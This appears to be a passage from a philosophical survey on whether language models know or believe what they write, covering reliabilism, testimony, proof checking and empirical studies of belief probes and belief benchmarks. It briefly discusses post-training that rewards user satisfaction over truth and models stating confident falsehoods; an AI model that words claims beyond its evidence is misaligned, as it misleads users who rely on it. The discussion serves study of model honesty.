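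The same problem arises for models. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers that the capital of the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, was Mafeking, a town outside the protectorate's borders. Several descriptions fit what it did:

| Description of the process | How often it gives a right answer |
|---|---|
| Naming capitals | Nearly always |
| Answering hard specialist questions | About 87% of the time |
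| Giving this one answer on this one occasion | Always |

If the model named a capital, its answer looks like knowledge. If it answered a hard question about colonial history, the case is weaker.

One solution is to use whatever description people find natural. Most people shown a picture of a Labrador call it a dog, not an animal or a Labrador. Martin Jönsson found similar agreement about ways of forming beliefs. He showed people clips from *CSI* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Beliefs rated as more justified also tended to come from methods rated as more reliable. But there is no settled everyday word for what a model does when it answers from its parameters. People might say it remembered, worked out or guessed the answer.

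Lyons would instead describe the process by its algorithm and any factors that systematically affect how well it works, such as lighting for vision. For a model, these factors might include the temperature and thinking settings. But a model does the same kind of calculation for every question, so the algorithm and settings do not distinguish questions about present-day capitals from questions about the heating value of coal coke.

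Goldman tentatively suggested ignoring subject matter when describing the process that produces a belief. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he says would be a perfectly reliable process, and Goldman did not want to count such beliefs as justified. This rule excludes "naming capitals" as a description of the model's process. But it would also make the model's answer about Canberra less justified because the model does badly at chemistry, and we don't judge people that way.

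Goldman's remarks about memory suggest a better approach. He notes that distinct memories are more reliable than hazy ones, whatever they are about. The closest equivalent in a model is how often it repeats the same answer, which Wei and colleagues found to be a useful guide to whether the answer is right. The description "recalling a fact when at least 95 of 100 attempts agree" applies to any subject and separates firm answers from shaky ones. A model can still repeat a falsehood, and someone has to choose 95 instead of 90, but that choice is much less arbitrary than choosing between "capitals" and "colonial history".

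Goldman also replied that nobody needs a perfect description of a method to recognise that it is reliable. If Geraldine keeps making more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, a friend watching can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. This kind of judgement works well when the next attempt resembles the earlier ones. But people ask chatbots about almost anything, and a good record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of accuracy on another. Developers also update their models, so the product someone tested in January may contain a different model by June.

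### How often can a knower be wrong?

Goldman gave no minimum success rate, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague, but he said that a process can justify beliefs even if it sometimes produces false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rate must presumably be well above 50 per cent. Armstrong's stricter theory requires a guarantee of truth.

If a source is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a reader who takes 100 facts from it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right. At 87 per cent, the chance of getting all of just ten facts right is about one in four. The reader may still know each true fact separately, but would be unwise to assume that the whole list is correct.

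A method can also be right almost every time without giving knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, but most philosophers deny that the person knows this before the draw. After the draw, the person can learn the result from a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint results more than once in a million times. The newspaper's report depends on which ticket won, while the odds were the same for every ticket. To count as knowledge, a model's answer may likewise need the right connection to the fact as well as a high chance of being true.

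The acceptable error rate may also depend on what someone will do with the answer. A rate of 1 per cent is fine for a pub quiz but alarming for drug doses. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing the reliability of beliefs based on computer output requires considering the ethical stakes.

### A worked example of safety

The numbers in this example are invented. A small model answers each of two questions eight times:

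| Question | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 8 | 0 |
| Which famous Australian city is the country's capital? | 3 | 5 |

The word "famous" pushes the model towards Sydney. The gap between the two questions is exaggerated, since Calderon and Yona found no detectable effect from simply rewording questions. Suppose one person asks the plain question, another asks about the famous city, and both happen to get the answer "Canberra".

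A reliabilist would probably count the answer to the plain question as knowledge but not the answer to the "famous city" question, because a process that is right three times in eight is unreliable. But if the process is "answering questions about Australia's capital", it was right 11 times out of 16, or 69 per cent, and both answers are equally doubtful as knowledge. Even eight out of eight is weak evidence of high reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 70 per cent would get all eight right about 6 per cent of the time.

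A safety theorist asks whether the model could easily have given a false answer. The "famous city" answer is unsafe, since another run would probably have produced "Sydney". It resembles the case of Henry, who points at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Henry doesn't know it is a barn because he could easily have pointed at a fake.

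Judging from eight runs, the answer to the plain question seems safe. Someone might object that the user could easily have added the word "famous". The force of this objection depends on whether asking about a famous city counts as the same method, which is the generality problem again. Beddor and Carlotta Pavese propose considering only situations at least as normal as the real one. If the leading question is less normal than the plain one, the model's mistakes on it don't count against its answer to the plain question.

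Virtue theorists would ask whether the model was right because of its own ability. On Sosa's view, the plain answer could be knowledge if it came from a stored fact that the model can reliably use under ordinary conditions. The other answer is harder to judge. A low success rate doesn't prove that a particular success was luck, since a batter who hits three balls in ten may still hit those three through skill. But the stored fact only made "Canberra" a possible answer, and a random draw selected it, which looks more like the archer whose arrow the wind happened to blow back on course. On Zagzebski's view, which also considers motives, neither answer is knowledge unless the model cares about truth.

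### Can a reader learn from a source that doesn't know?

Readers do have beliefs, so they might gain knowledge from a model even if the model has none. Many philosophers once thought this couldn't happen with testimony, where people form beliefs by taking someone's word. On their view, speakers can pass on only knowledge they have themselves.

Jennifer Lackey challenged this view in *Learning from Words* (2008) with the example of Stella, a creationist schoolteacher. Stella thinks it is her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it. But her pupils seem to learn it from her, and they would learn it just as reliably as from a teacher who accepted evolution.

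A defender of the older view can reply that biologists have the knowledge and Stella only relays it. That reply doesn't apply to Lackey's example of Bertha, who isn't relaying what anyone told her. A brain injury makes Bertha believe that every deer she sees is a horse, but it also makes her consistently lie and report a deer. Someone who knows how accurate her reports are can learn from her that there is a deer on the path, although she doesn't know it herself. The example is far-fetched, but it suggests that a speaker's statements can be reliable even when her beliefs are not.

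When a model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it resembles Stella in relaying what other people know. Many people knew this fact and wrote it down, and their sentences were in the model's training text. But if a model discovers something new, nobody yet has the knowledge for it to relay. Beisbart mentions OpenAI's claim in 2026 that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and adds that disputes about the discovery remain. If such a result is correct and readers can learn from it, they gain knowledge that no person had before.

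*Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines principles that seem to rule this out. Under one such principle, about reasoning, people can know a conclusion only if they know the premises they drew it from. Warfield's case of the speaker who miscounted the audience but knew there were enough handouts is a counterexample. The cases of Stella and Bertha are counterexamples to the matching principle about testimony.

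The source must still be reliable enough. Sanford Goldberg imagines a witness whose belief is not quite justified, and a listener who hears and understands the witness perfectly. Goldberg argues that the listener doesn't gain knowledge, even if the witness is right. Similarly, careful reading can't turn a model's answer into knowledge if the model is too unreliable on that subject.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

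Philosophers disagree about whether believing a chatbot is more like believing a person or reading a gauge. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that passing on knowledge through testimony requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both comparisons and proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses when this helps answer a question, much as a scientist might use a simplified model.

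Whether model output is treated as testimony or as an instrument reading may affect how much evidence a reader needs. Some philosophers think people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, while others think listeners always need positive reasons to trust a speaker. Someone using an instrument would normally want to know that it had been tested. Even on the more trusting view of testimony, readers of model output often have a reason for doubt, because they have heard about hallucinations and most are poor at spotting false answers. So they need some evidence that the model is reliable on the kind of question they are asking.

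A model's own answers can't provide that evidence. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she decides the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything else. Someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions, believes every answer and concludes that it got all 50 right makes the same mistake.

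Independent tests avoid this circle. Beisbart's main example is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with experimental data show that a high proportion of its predictions are very accurate. Beisbart thinks people are therefore justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. AlphaFold 2 always does the same kind of task, so its record is a good guide to its next result. A chatbot's record is harder to apply, because the next question may be much more obscure than the test questions.

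Such records matter partly because nobody can follow all the calculations inside a large AI system. Durán (2025) defends "computational reliabilism", the view that an algorithm's outputs can be justified without making the algorithm transparent. His example is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers using BenevolentAI's system identified in 2020 as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Durán looks to the system's reliability to explain what justified the researchers in preferring baricitinib to other drugs.

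Schmidt and Blatt accept much of this approach but add that people who act on a result need a justification available to them as well as a reliable system. They think this justification usually depends on institutions that divide up the work of checking. A chatbot user, for example, could consult an independent benchmark in the relevant subject. Someone who believes a reliable model without knowing its record is in much the same position as Truetemp, but learning that it is right 99 per cent of the time on similar questions would put them closer to a person reading a tested thermometer.

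### Unchecked answers and checked proofs

Two identical sentences can have very different support. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might report this after using a calibrated instrument, and its records, standard samples and later tests could reveal a mistake. A language model might write the same sentence because figures like 3.2 are common in such reports. The model's figure could be right, but nothing about this sample helped to produce it.

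According to Reynolds, the difference is whether a new error can be detected and corrected. A model that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors that appear has a way to correct mistakes that a model writing the program in one go lacks. The check has to be independent enough to expose the error. Asking the model the same question again can reveal that its answers conflict, but not that they are all wrong in the same way.

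Mathematics has the strongest checks. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and established results, however persuasive the proof sounds. Readers who trust a language model's unchecked proof depend on the model's reliability. If Lean accepts the proof, they depend on Lean's reliability instead, so the accepted proof is just as trustworthy even if the model is usually wrong.

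For example, suppose that only one in every 100 proofs a model writes is valid, and that the checker accepts every valid proof and one in every million invalid proofs. Out of 100 million proofs, the checker would accept a million valid ones and about 99 invalid ones, so an accepted proof would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Without the checker, a proof chosen at random would have a 99 per cent chance of being wrong.

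Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, because Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Once that is checked, a reader can know that the theorem is true without following the proof. Angjelin Hila calls such proofs the sharpest case of reliable knowledge that people can use without understanding it, in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026). Hila worries that people will leave justification to machines altogether. A checked proof doesn't remove that worry, since most readers will understand neither the proof nor the checker, but it does give them a good reason to believe the result.

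Few everyday questions can be checked this way. No program can work out Adam Kalai's birthday from the rules of logic, and the heating value of coal coke has to be measured. A reader can look such facts up, but a reader who confirms the figure of 24.8 in a handbook gets their justification mainly from the handbook.

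## Does a model believe or assert what it writes?

A model could be as reliable as a handbook about coal coke and still know nothing about it if the model has no beliefs, because most accounts of knowledge require belief. Belief also matters for assertion, the act of putting a statement forward as true. When a chatbot writes "24.8", readers usually take it as a claim that somebody stands behind. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker needs to make such a claim properly.

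Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. His rule explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd even though it could easily be true, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement. If models know nothing, then either every factual sentence they write breaks the rule, or they aren't asserting anything and the rule doesn't apply.

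Some philosophers defend weaker norms. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares a belief norm, which lets people assert only what they believe, with a justification norm, which lets them assert only what they have proper justification for. Stella, the creationist who teaches her class about evolution, breaks the belief norm but follows the justification norm. If a model can assert anything, DeepSeek-V3 broke the justification norm, because it had no good grounds for any of the three birthdays it gave for Adam Kalai.

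### Speech without concern for truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1986 essay that bullshitters differ from liars because they don't care whether what they say is true, while liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

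Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they reflect its developers' goal of producing text that could pass for a person's, and such text need not be true.

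Neither ChatGPT nor a rock intends to convey the truth, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, can be called a bullshitter because it produces sentences that look like statements of fact. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, since it presents itself as an ordinary conversation partner, but they accept that this depends on controversial views about the mind.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues against the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world correctly and occasionally slips. The same process produces the true answers and the false ones. On this view, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, and that answer is no more a sincere assertion than "Sydney" would be.

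Fisher thinks this is hasty. If models have no intentions, it is doubtful that they say anything, any more than stones on a beach say "hi" when they happen to form the word. And something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore defines bullshitting without mentioning attitudes. On this definition, a model bullshits when it answers a request for facts with a statement it has not first assessed as true or false.

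On Fisher's definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of how John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. In November it answered the same prompt by stating that there was no record of such an incident. Two conversations are weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same question within minutes. But later models decline many questions that they would probably get wrong.

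The argument also infers how a model works from what it is for, which is a weak step. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that evolution favoured humans for reproducing rather than for tracking the truth, yet humans do track it on at least some subjects. A model trained to predict text might likewise track truth because this helps it predict, so we can't tell from its design alone whether it does.

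In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the bullshit critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge also presents evidence that using the word "bullshit" in education undermines attempts to reduce the harm from AI tools. That is a reason for teachers to avoid the word, but it doesn't show that the word is inaccurate.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces the Bullshit Index, which is meant to measure how indifferent a model is to truth. Any such index needs a way to determine what a model takes to be true, and probes of the model's activations are not yet reliable enough to provide one.

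### Rewarding the appearance of knowledge

DeVilling accepts Frankfurt's analysis and blames models' indifference to truth on post-training, which rewards them according to how satisfied people are and does nothing to push them towards the truth. To assert something is to present oneself as being in a position to make the claim. A model without access to shipping records presents itself this way when it tells a customer to expect a parcel in three to five business days, but it isn't in a position to make that claim. DeVilling doesn't claim that models intend to deceive, or even that they have beliefs.

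DeVilling's remedy is to make the confidence of a model's wording match its evidence. The proposed measure is

Φ = confidence expressed / support from evidence

A Φ near 1 means that the wording fits the evidence, and a much higher Φ means that the model is overconfident. If an answer had a support of 0.5 and the model worded it with full confidence, scored as 1, Φ would be 2. DeVilling concedes that support is hard to measure. For example, how well a sentence fits the training text doesn't show whether it is justified.

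Truth has some influence on post-training, because people who rate responses notice some falsehoods. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on such ratings, added unsupported information to its answers about half as often as GPT-3 did. Developers can also directly reward a model for saying "I don't know." DeVilling cites research in which this made models more truthful, although people found them less helpful.

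Models also differ in how readily they assert an answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini. This shows that a model can be fluent without answering every question, though the results don't show which part of training caused the difference between the two models.

A model trained with penalties for wrong answers could track the truth even if it were optimizing only for its score. An accountant who checks the figures purely for fear of dismissal still checks them, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. So it matters whether anything inside a model tracks truth and affects what the model writes.

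### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Economists can infer what people believe from the bets they prefer. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This method doesn't work on a language model, because the model can't receive money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four criteria for calling such a state a belief, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

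Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should have learned. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and a state that was usually wrong couldn't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, not about monetary policy. Probes find states that are accurate about simple factual statements, but those states may track what most people believe instead of what is true.

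Coherence requires related sentences to get matching verdicts. If the state marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should work for combinations as well, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If the state comes in degrees, those degrees should obey the laws of probability, including

P(not p) = 1 − P(p)

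P(p and q) ≤ P(p)

A model that is 90 per cent confident that Paris is in France should be 10 per cent confident that it isn't. Researchers can test this kind of coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's confidence in the two answers should still add up to 100 per cent.

The evidence on coherence is mixed. Later truth probes handle negated sentences better than early ones, but some still fail when "larger than" becomes "smaller than". Coherence alone also isn't enough to show belief, because an internal state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be coherent too.

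Uniformity requires the same state to mark truth in every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer themselves. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein reported weak evidence against uniformity, because the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Later work by Armstrong and colleagues on small models also gives evidence against it. A model might still keep track of truth using different states in different cases. Herrmann and Levinstein would then say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single state that represents them.

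The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to write. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the state works as a belief, the model should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, and might suggest a newspaper instead. Researchers have tried simpler tests, changing a supposed truth signal and checking whether the model still labels statements correctly. Tests on a wider range of tasks are difficult because a belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself, since a speaker can use accurate beliefs either to inform people or to deceive them.

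None of these experiments has found a single state that meets all four criteria. The features for familiar names in Gemma 2 come close to meeting the criterion of use, since strengthening them makes the model answer questions it would otherwise decline. But they track whether a name is familiar rather than whether a sentence is true.

### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them, and that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. They therefore don't need to find a belief inside the model. A good explanation is simple and makes accurate predictions, including about what the system would do in other circumstances. For example, we can explain why someone buys a cup of coffee by saying that they want coffee and believe that the shop sells it, which is far simpler than describing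 what their cells do. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, so on this view apples have no desires.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this view to argue that models may have beliefs. They first defend the opposite position, that a model only passes on what people wrote, as a library or photocopier does. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no thoughts, because it copies a sentence somebody wrote. A model's new sentences can inherit their meaning in a similar way, since the words and the patterns that make them intelligible come from human text. A model's output "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is therefore meaningful, though false.

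Invented names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state true facts about that person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the reaction that followed. Starlight is plainly Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A simple explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

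The reference might instead come from people's intentions at some other stage, such as those of the user who wrote the prompt. But Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a program that picked words at random had happened to produce the same prompt, with no user intending anything. They find it more promising to say that readers supply the meaning, but that view has to explain why marks the wind makes in sand mean nothing, even if a reader can make sense of them.

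They conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that models have beliefs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives interpretationism a 40 per cent chance of being true. The Starlight example raises the probability that models have beliefs from 50 to 80 per cent if interpretationism is true, and leaves it at 10 per cent if interpretationism is false. That person's overall confidence that models have beliefs then rises from 26 to 38 per cent.

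The example is a single response from GPT-4. Lederman and Mahowald describe a stronger test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, but they assume, without testing, that models can do this.

Beliefs also explain a model's behaviour better for some facts than for others. If we suppose that a leading model believes Canberra is Australia's capital, we can predict its answers to many questions. But attributing to DeepSeek-V3 the belief that Kalai was born on 3 July doesn't predict its answer when someone asks again. An interpretationist can therefore say that a model has some beliefs but not others.

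Hicks, Humphries and Slater also consider this approach, but they think that ascribing a desire to tell the truth to ChatGPT leads to bad predictions, and that supposing it aims to seem like a person leads to better ones. That supposition may have been fair to a model that made up a story about John Major and a pond. It predicts Gemini 4 Carbon's behavior much less well, since that model declines most of the AA-Omniscience questions it can't answer correctly.

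### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half denies. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. Someone who understands assertion should therefore object to the sentence when a speaker asserts it but not when a speaker reads it out.

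Zheng and colleagues tested whether models do this. They used twelve models, with thinking on and off: eleven with public parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They selected 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated, and gave each one three endings:

- "but that's okay", which is coherent;
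- "but I don't believe that", which is Moore's case; and
- "but it isn't", which is a contradiction.

The models were asked whether each sentence made sense if a character called Robin sincerely said it. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, the same order in which people rank them. The models were no more likely to accept Moore's sentences after rewording, so they hadn't simply memorised a particular wording.

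In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. This raised acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 percentage points when the models used thinking and by 40 when they didn't. It changed acceptance of coherent sentences by only 6 and 15 points. It also had little effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half was not on the worksheet. So the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the statement or reading it out.

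The researchers then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They used a standard model of conversation, in which a listener interprets a sentence by asking when a speaker would have chosen it. In simplified form,

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / T(u)

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

S is the probability that a speaker in situation s says sentence u. A is 1 if the rules of speech allow u in s and 0 if they don't. T is the number of situations in which u is literally true. The speaker prefers sentences with a low T because they narrow down the possibilities. L is the probability a listener gives to s after hearing u, and P is how likely s was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

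The table applies the two norms to "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". The skywalk here is a high walkway with a glass floor.

| Robin's situation | Literally true? | Allowed by the belief norm? | Allowed by the justification norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe, and she has checked and believes it | No | No | No |
| It is safe, but she has no evidence and no view | Yes | No | No |
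| It is safe and she has seen the evidence, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is unsafe, and she is reading "The skywalk is safe" aloud | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last row Robin isn't asserting that the skywalk is safe, so neither norm rules out her saying it. She could read out "The skywalk is safe", which is literally true in three of the four situations, or add that she doesn't believe it, which makes the sentence true in only two. These options have weights of 1/3 and 1/2, so the formula gives them probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. If a norm rules out a sentence in a situation, A is zero there, so a listener who hears the sentence should rule out that situation.

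Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each of twelve situations, up from four. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was given what she said. Most models' predictions of what Robin would say came closest to the belief norm. Nearly all predicted that a frightened Robin would say the skywalk was *not* safe, contrary to her own evidence.

Most models didn't apply the same norm when they interpreted what Robin had said. Many predicted that a frightened Robin would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", yet treated her fear as a likely explanation when she did. With thinking on, the four groups of models accepted 27 to 58 per cent of the situations their own predictions had ruled out, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without thinking.

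The models' thinking suggested another source for their judgements. When Robin's sentence had no context, the models cited a rule in 70 per cent of the thinking texts, such as Moore's paradox itself or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. Across all 1,741 texts, no model worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned that such sentences are odd, but not what asserting something requires of a speaker.

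This conclusion seems right for most of the models tested, though thinking text doesn't always reflect the calculations behind an answer. The second part of the study also has no human comparison, and people may be inconsistent in the same way. The experiment tests how models judge Robin, so it doesn't show whether the models' own statements are assertions.

### Using the words "believe" and "know"

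In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. They collected 500 true statements from ten subjects, altered each one to make a false version, and used the 1,000 statements to create KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. In one question, a user says they believe that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol, then asks whether they believe this. The right answer is yes, because the user has just said so. GPT-4o answered no, on the grounds that an octothorpe is the # symbol.

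Suzgun and colleagues tested fifteen models, from families including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models confirmed that a user held a belief 92.1 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. They did better with beliefs attributed to someone else, at 80.7 per cent. They also didn't consistently treat "know" as implying truth, especially in layered questions such as whether James knows that Mary knows something. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

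The models correctly recognised 92.1 per cent of true statements that came after "I know", compared with 85.7 per cent of those without such a cue. Suzgun and colleagues worry that this shows the models rely on surface wording. But "know" is factive, meaning that only true things can be known, so a model that understood the word would have some reason to treat it as a sign of truth, though people often claim to know things that are false.

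Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test of users' beliefs on ten newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, using 18 expressions. For "I believe", models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points for "I vaguely remember", but for "I seriously doubt" models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. Results for a single verb are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle belief in general.

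Nguyen and Salim traced most of the errors to confusion about the task. The models often checked whether the claim was true, instead of whether the user believed it. When their thinking included such a check, they were right about false beliefs 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent otherwise. Changing the instructions had a large effect, as these accuracy figures for false claims show:

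| What the user says | No extra instruction | Told to check the claim | Told not to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The right answer to all these questions is yes, so part of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to say yes. Another experiment, which controlled for this, reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. Its accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy in judging the same kind of claim false fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The method had little or no consistent effect on the other nine models.

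The questions are also odd, since people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. Someone who did might well be asking whether the belief was correct, and in most conversations correcting them would be more useful than answering "yes".

Using the word "know" correctly is different from knowing something. A dog can know where its bowl is without having any words, and a simple program could get every one of Nguyen and Salim's questions right by always answering yes. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer about what the user believed because it correctly recalled what an octothorpe is. It mishandled the word "believe", but the error is also some evidence that the model had stored the fact, and a system that paid no attention to truth would be unlikely to make it.

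## Is a language model a knower, or a tool that knowers use?

A typography guide contains the fact that an octothorpe is the # symbol, but nobody thinks the guide knows it. Unlike the guide, GPT-4o can answer questions about the symbol, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some regard a language model as a tool, like a map, and think only the people who make and use it know anything. Others think it has a limited kind of knowledge, consisting of what it can do. A few think it knows things much as people do. In Fierro and colleagues' survey, only 11 per cent of philosophers said the models of the time had knowledge.

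### What the bare model leaves out

Shanahan denies that the bare model, the part of a chatbot that calculates probabilities for the next token, really knows anything. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it produces "Neil Armstrong". Given text about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, it produces "the Shire". The first answer is true in the real world and the second only in Tolkien's novels. This difference matters to readers, but the model is calculating probabilities for the next token in both cases.

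A person who answers a question can do much more than a simple chatbot can. In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know and that she may believe him. If she doubts the answer, he can look it up, ask someone better informed or argue the point, and he can change his mind. Shanahan follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that language makes sense only as part of shared human activities like these. A simple chatbot can produce the word "true" but can't do most of what people do with that word.

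Several philosophers object to arguments that infer what a model lacks from a description of how it works. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "just an X" fallacy. A model can be a kind of autocomplete without being *just* autocomplete, in the same way that a hundred-dollar bill can be made of linen and cotton without being worthless. A sceptic could add that text prediction explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that the sceptic gives up the sceptical view if "everything" includes understanding questions, and assumes the conclusion if it doesn't. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that such "Justaism" never specifies which critical capacity models lack.

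Shanahan denies making this mistake. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that his remarks about what models "literally" believe were about word use: "believes" is sometimes the wrong word for a model even when it would be the right word for a person who said the same thing. The objection therefore works better against slogans such as "autocomplete on steroids" than against Shanahan. But one claim in his original paper is still vulnerable, namely that the bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Researchers can test that claim, and the mixed results from truth probes leave it open.

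Shanahan thinks the word "belief" fits better as developers build more around the bare model. The word applies most naturally when someone who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back. A text-only chatbot can't do this. People may say that it "thinks" something, but they also say, without meaning it literally, that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

A system that accepts images comes closer to being a knower than one limited to text, although it may label a picture "dog" because the picture shows a kennel. Shanahan suggested that talk of belief would be less problematic if a system checked its guesses about images and adjusted its model to avoid repeating mistakes. Systems that search the web, run programs or control a robot come closer still. But Shanahan was cautious even about SayCan, a 2022 robot whose language model suggested steps such as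 finding a sponge. Separate software judged whether the robot could carry out each step, and the model had learned language from text alone rather than by living among people who speak it.

Many assistants now accept images, search the web and run programs, so on this view the case for ascribing beliefs to them is stronger than it was in 2022. The case may extend to facts they don't check, because Shanahan requires that a system be able to update its beliefs in the light of evidence, not that it test every one. Someone who has never looked up the capital of Australia can still believe that it is Canberra, and perhaps an assistant can too if it would drop the belief when a search contradicted it.

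Most assistants meet this requirement only for the length of a conversation. If a search shows that a remembered fact is out of date, the assistant can use the updated fact in its next reply. But its parameters stay the same, so it may give another user the old answer if it doesn't search again.

### Knowledge as a set of abilities

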